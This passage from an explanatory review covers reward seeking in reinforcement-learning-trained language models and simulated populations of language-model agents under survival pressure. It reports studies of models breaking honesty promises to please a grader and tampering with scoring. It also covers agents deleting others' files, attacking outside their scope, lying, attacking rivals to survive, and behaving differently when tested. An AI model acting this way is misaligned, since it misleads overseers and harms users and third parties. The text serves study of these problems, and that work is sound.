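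The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model (checkpoints) saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had explicitly promised to be honest but had to break that promise to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

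| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues see this as some evidence that the model's good behaviour depended on what it thought would earn reward.

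This is strong evidence that beliefs about a grader can affect a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about how common the effect is. The checkpoints came from one training run, and the effect varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training data, so the failed replication doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning won't always make a model more reward-seeking.

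Where reward seeking arises, it may be difficult to train away. Ellefsen and colleagues fixed their food-and-poison task by shuffling the objects, which made networks that relied on alternation score badly. A model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards would keep scoring well after such a change. Penalising bad behaviour could teach it only that this grader penalises that behaviour.

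Training models to exploit tests can also strengthen the tendency. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common than others. It describes the training pressures behind these changes quantitatively, so that researchers can test competing explanations.

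*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine varied training as one possible pressure toward reward seeking. The model predicts that more variety makes reward seeking more likely, because seeking reward works in many environments. Enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

An invented example shows why. A model gets 100 rounds of training, divided equally among some number of environments. In each environment, it can use a local trick that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. A strategy becomes 10% stronger in each round where it is useful. The general strategy starts out one-thousandth as strong as each local trick.

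| Number of environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy's final strength relative to a local trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13,781 times | 13,781 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 117 times | 13,781 times | 0.12 |
| 4 | 10.8 times | 13,781 times | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 13,781 times | 5.3 |

With four environments, the general strategy has already overtaken the local tricks, because it is practiced in every round and each trick in only 25.

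This argument depends on how easily the general strategy transfers between environments and how hard the local skills are to learn. If a local skill takes only a few rounds to master, the general strategy has less of an advantage. Generality also isn't specific to reward seeking. One commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic and carefully doing what the user asked probably generalise well.

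Variety can therefore explain why general strategies beat local tricks, but not why a model would seek reward instead of trying to do what its developers intend. That depends on how often graders reward something other than the intended behaviour. If every grader rewarded only the intended behaviour, both strategies would score equally well, and the model's earlier habits could determine which one it adopts. If some graders reward shortcuts, a reward seeker can score higher in those environments without scoring lower in the others.

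The prediction matters because current training is extremely varied. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says that reinforcement learning now uses more computation than the original training on text, and puts the number of environments at about a million. With that many environments, it is much harder to check every grader for loopholes.

Still, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that reward seeking is not inevitable, because other motivations could also lead a model to behave in ways that training favours. A model that wants to do what its developers intend can sometimes score nearly as well as a reward seeker. Inoculation prompting can help it do so. The training instructions openly allow the behaviour that a faulty score rewards, so the model can exploit the score without disobeying its developers.

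### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

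| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and even the three Google models differ nearly eightfold. This is good evidence that training models by score doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, so the differences probably depend partly on how developers train their models. But the rates don't show which methods mattered, and they measure cheating rather than the reward seeking that Højmark and colleagues studied. The deleted file could have been the result of carelessness.

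A low rate could also mean that a model suspects it is being tested and behaves well only then. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning the answers in training, but a model might still notice that a scenario looks artificial. In Højmark and colleagues' examples, some models that were told directly what a grader preferred treated this as a trap and chose the other option.

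Results from one kind of test may not carry over to another. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment more often than two older OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have improved this behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the newer model's 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios can't confirm that.

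AISI also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated. When asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

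Developers can make cheating much rarer, but nobody has shown that they can eliminate it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models could cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### Changing how training selects

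Choosing a score that is harder to exploit can reduce cheating. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning the results seemed or by a pass-or-fail test on models with planted behaviours. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

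Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This method proved more robust. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With these changes, a small model matched a much larger one on their main evaluation.

Another option is to detect cheating during training and penalise it. But this also selects for cheating that the detector misses, which is how Ofria ended up with organisms that passed his filter. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAFT, designed to avoid this problem. When a monitor detects cheating, the training algorithm stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of weights, which the researchers remove afterwards. Detected cheating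 isn't penalised, so there is less pressure to hide it. In experiments, removing the weights could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though the researchers tested only small models and simple monitors.

A more radical change is to stop using gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained all the weights of language models with billions of parameters by a method closer to mutation and selection, and report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. In the standard form of an evolution strategy, the algorithm makes n copies of the network, adds different random noise εₖ to the weights of each copy, and measures each copy's score Rₖ. It then updates the original weights θ by

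θ ← θ + (α/n) Σ Rₖεₖ,

where α sets the size of the step. Noise that came with a high score therefore has more influence on the next version.

This could plausibly reduce cheating because the method favours weights that still score well after small random changes. A loophole that depends on very precise weights will fail in many of the noisy copies and gain little. Selection in Avida favours robust genomes at high mutation rates for a similar reason.

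But many loopholes are robust. Many different weights can produce the spinning of Watson and Ficici's robots, for example, so it would do well under an evolution strategy. Sims's falling creatures, Krcah's tall jumpers and GenProg's empty lists all came from evolutionary search, so avoiding gradients doesn't prevent a population from exploiting a faulty score.

Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about particular tasks and training settings than about evolution strategies in general. A stronger test would compare both methods at equal levels of real performance on the same tasks with known loopholes, some that need precise weights and some that don't. Without matching performance, one method might produce less cheating only because it had made less progress towards a high score of any kind.

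## Populations of language-model agents under survival pressure

Researchers can put many copies of a trained language model into a simulated world where agents can starve, without changing the model's weights. At each step, a program describes an agent's surroundings in words, and the model replies with an action. These agents plan, bargain and lie. The networks in the Harvard team's world, which started out random, did none of these things.

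But the model could do all of this before the simulation started. It learned from human writing, much of it about people who are hungry, threatened or competing with each other. When such an agent hoards food or forms an alliance, survival pressure may only have triggered a habit it already had. Mind-like behaviour in these agents is therefore not evidence that the pressure created it.

Researchers could test whether a behaviour depends on survival pressure by running the same model in the same world with hunger and death switched off. If the behaviour were just as common, it would not depend on that pressure. If it disappeared, it would, but the model might simply be reacting to the danger described in its input. To show that selection had improved the agents, researchers would have to put founders and distant descendants into identical new worlds and find that the descendants did better.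 They would also need a lockstep run like Polyworld's, in which births and deaths do not depend on behaviour, and should find no such improvement there.

Because the model's weights stay fixed, descendants can differ from founders only in what the designers let agents pass on, such as personality settings, written notes or program code.

### Shared notes in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, all run by the same model. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy and loses one per step. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. It can eat, give energy to a neighbour or take it from one, and spend energy to have a child. It can also write a text, which the researchers call an artefact, and leave it on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. Artefacts can outlast the agents that wrote them, whereas an agent's memory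 is a short note that it rewrites at every step.

A child runs on the same model as its parent. It inherits only a list of personality traits, such as openness and dominance. The program changes these traits slightly and inserts them into the child's prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. The program doesn't use a score to choose which agents reproduce, so only survival pressure acts on the traits.

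The agents wrote a great deal, including lists of food locations, divisions of the grid into zones and rules for sharing energy. One agent left path markers to find its own way, and others later used them to reach food. Late in one run, the artefacts included orders for everyone to report to a "command hub" and manifestos for freedom written in response. One agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that this would keep others away. This agent represented what others would believe, which Floreano's signalling robots could not do because their networks were far too small. But models learn about deception from text, so survival pressure alone may not explain the behaviour.

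A run can produce thousands of artefacts, so the researchers used other language models to read the logs, score each new artefact's novelty from 0 to 5, and infer which earlier artefacts had influenced it. These links form a family tree of artefacts. The researchers calculated the texts' complexity separately, from features such as rare words, nested sentences and how poorly the text compressed. They ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

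| Version | Average duration in steps | Artefacts per agent | Complexity of artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Prompt urges agents to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Agents cannot read artefacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

Agents clearly built more on earlier work when they could read artefacts. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 artefacts in the main version and 51 in the version where agents could not read them, even though populations in the second version lasted longer. The chains in the second version are a reason to treat this measure with caution, because although ideas could still have travelled through messages and memory, the judges may also have mistaken resemblance for influence. Most artefacts were repetitive, and only about 0.4% of those in the main version scored above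 3 for novelty.

Survival pressure seems to have contributed little to this culture. Populations lasted longest when nobody could read the artefacts, so there is no sign that accumulated knowledge kept them alive. *TerraLingua* suggests that these agents had less to process. The creative populations produced the most complex texts, but on average they died out after little more than one lifespan, so they had almost no time to evolve. Removing the inherited personalities left complexity at 0.68, the same as in the main version.

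The timing also suggests that the agents already had the idea of a wiki when the simulation began. One group had a "collaboration wiki" by step 30, when even an agent that had eaten nothing would normally still have 20 units of energy.

Selection could still have acted on the artefacts, since agents copied and extended some and ignored others. The texts would then be evolving, with the models reading and rewriting them. Testing whether this requires survival pressure would take a run without death, which the researchers did not include. The runs with plentiful food cannot replace it, because agents in them still aged and died, and were still told so in the prompt.

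### Attacks, sharing and a deadly errand

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. The prompt explained that agents would die if their energy ran out, but didn't tell them to stay alive. It also listed what they could do, including share energy or "attack and kill" another agent to take its energy.

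In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another, an agent had to fetch treasure from the north, either along a safe path or across a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. The table lists the percentage of trials in which each model showed each behavior.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Pursued treasure, safe path | Pursued treasure, poison |
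| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

The published percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's 83% means five attacks in six trials. Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but two of the models they describe as larger, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked.

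They also see "genuine survival instincts" in these results, but the game condition suggests another reading. It added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The hunger was the same, yet GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is real, GPT-4o was responding to the kind of scenario it was given as well as to its energy level.

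The poison test has a different problem. An agent that expects to die soon after stepping on poison could turn back because it reasonably doubts that it can reach the treasure, even if it doesn't care whether it survives. A fairer test would guarantee that the agent could reach the treasure before it died.

Neither test involved selection. Reproducing required 150 units, far more than the starving agents had, and no agent inherited anything. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This is the most plausible explanation, and it means the study measures tendencies the models had before they entered the simulation.

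In a separate run with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But reproducing was one of only six available actions, so agents that chose at random would also have reproduced occasionally. Comparing the two populations would show how much of the growth exceeded what random choice would produce.

A simple control would keep the rules but change the wording, so that agents lose "points" and "leave" instead of losing energy and dying. Masumori and Ikegami tried three phrasings of the attack option and got similar results, but all three contained the word "attack".

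### Crime in Emergence World

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported on another simulated society. According to the article, the researchers say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to "evolve distinct personality traits and behaviors", but the developers' own report describes something rather different.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Agents had to spend credits to keep up their energy, and they could vote on laws, write blog posts, steal, punch and burn down buildings. The towns differed only in which language model ran the agents. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's blog post about the study, also titled *Emergence World*.

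| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

No new agents were born in any town, so nothing could evolve by natural selection. The agents' characters came largely from their prompts. One agent had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and another had instructions to take what it could. Every agent also had to maintain a quantity called influence. The prompt listed punching as one way to restore it, but also listed violence as a crime.

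Agents also did not need to commit crimes to survive. All ten Claude agents survived without committing any, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and died within a week because they neglected their own upkeep. The towns had the same rules and dangers, so the difference in outcomes is better evidence about the models than about survival pressure.

Even that evidence is limited. The figures come from one representative run per town, and Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town instead of 352. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. The blog post also says that Claude agents in the mixed town adopted "coercive tactics", but the paper reports three crimes in their 8,168 actions. Crime counts also miss some misconduct. The all-Claude town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which agents begged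 for credits while hiding the ones they had.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents in *Guardrails Between Agents*, and the violence returned. But one agent whose prompt encouraged violence committed most of the crimes, and runs with identical rules varied widely.

### Digital Red Queen

Selection can act on more when agents can pass on code. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, the game that influenced Tierra. In Core War, programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a shared memory. A language model, which doesn't play the game itself, writes new warriors and rewrites existing ones in place of random mutation.

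The process runs in rounds:

1. It starts with one warrior, for example one that a person wrote.
2. The model repeatedly modifies warriors, and the system tests each new version in battle against the winners of earlier rounds.
3. The system sorts the versions by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one of each kind. This preserves unusual designs that may become stepping stones.
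4. The best warrior of the round joins the list of opponents, and the next round begins.

Kumar and colleagues wrote the score that decides which warriors the system keeps, so this is selection on a score. The score itself measures survival. In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally:

fitness of warrior i = (N/T) Σ Aᵢ(t)/n(t),

where Aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is still running at step t and 0 if not, and n(t) is the number still running. In a duel, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5. If both last to the end, each gets 1.

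Without selection, a warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. Kumar and colleagues then evolved warriors against each human warrior separately, in a single round of 1,000 modifications. 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% of them because it had adapted to one opponent.

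Warriors became more general with further rounds. Across 96 independent runs, they could on average beat or tie with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors they had not seen in training. One of the strongest beat 80.1% and tied with another 4.4%. Keeping old opponents also reduced the cycling Miconi described. Warriors trained against a long history of opponents formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triangles than those that faced only the latest winner.

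Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written programs, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. This convergence is weak and shows up only in averages over many runs.

This experiment comes closest to separating the effect of selection from the effect of what the model already knew. The model and its instructions stayed the same throughout, so prior knowledge alone can't explain why later warriors were more general than earlier ones. That knowledge may still have helped, since the model may have read about Core War and some of the evolved warriors combine tactics that human players use. A parallel run with random mutations would show how much it sped up the search.

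The warriors also meet the test of succeeding in conditions that no ancestor faced, though only in a narrow sense. A warrior is a fixed program a few instructions long, and it doesn't work out how to deal with a new opponent. The best ones tended to start many parallel processes. An opponent has to stop all of them, so this strategy works against new opponents as well as familiar ones.

### The argument about "evolvable AI"

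In all these experiments the language model itself stayed the same. A 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, co-written by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, argues that AI models can themselves evolve. According to Open Forum's summary, *The evolution of AI* (2026), people copy models, the copies vary in their weights, design and training data, and some variants perform in ways that make people more likely to copy them. These are roughly Lewontin's conditions for evolution, which occurs wherever they hold, whether or not anyone intends it.

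The paper describes two ways AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people choose which variants to develop, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, variants compete with little oversight, and those that spread best become the most common. An AI might also speed up its own evolution by predicting which abilities it needs to survive and copying suitable code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. Szathmáry and his coauthors think this could lead to a major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life.

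One objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Languages and technologies also vary and spread unequally, so we can infer little from the conditions about how fast AI will evolve or what it will become. Open Forum's article makes a similar point about the supposed signs of a major transition. AI systems are growing, becoming more complex and working in teams, but these changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

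A more serious objection is that AI models don't yet evolve in anything like an ecosystem. Useful models spread because people copy them, and they would stop spreading if people stopped. Present-day AI is therefore more like selective breeding, where the result depends on what people select for.

Spore.fun's language-model agents controlled cryptocurrency wallets and had to earn money to persist and reproduce. That money comes from people, so an agent's income depends on whether people find it entertaining, useful or worth a bet. A language model can learn from human text how to attract attention, so success in such a market is hard to attribute to selection.

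An AI could plausibly foresee which changes it needs, but this is unproven. Digital Red Queen prompted a model for changes that might improve a warrior, but still needed many trials and a reliable test to find good ones. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which is far behind current systems, so better foresight may already be possible. The more accurately a model can predict which changes will work, the more its development would resemble engineering rather than natural selection.

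The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI may remain under human control if people direct its evolution as breeders direct that of domestic animals. The comparison is reasonable, but breeders can select only for what they observe, and Ofria's Avida organisms evolved to behave differently when he tested them.
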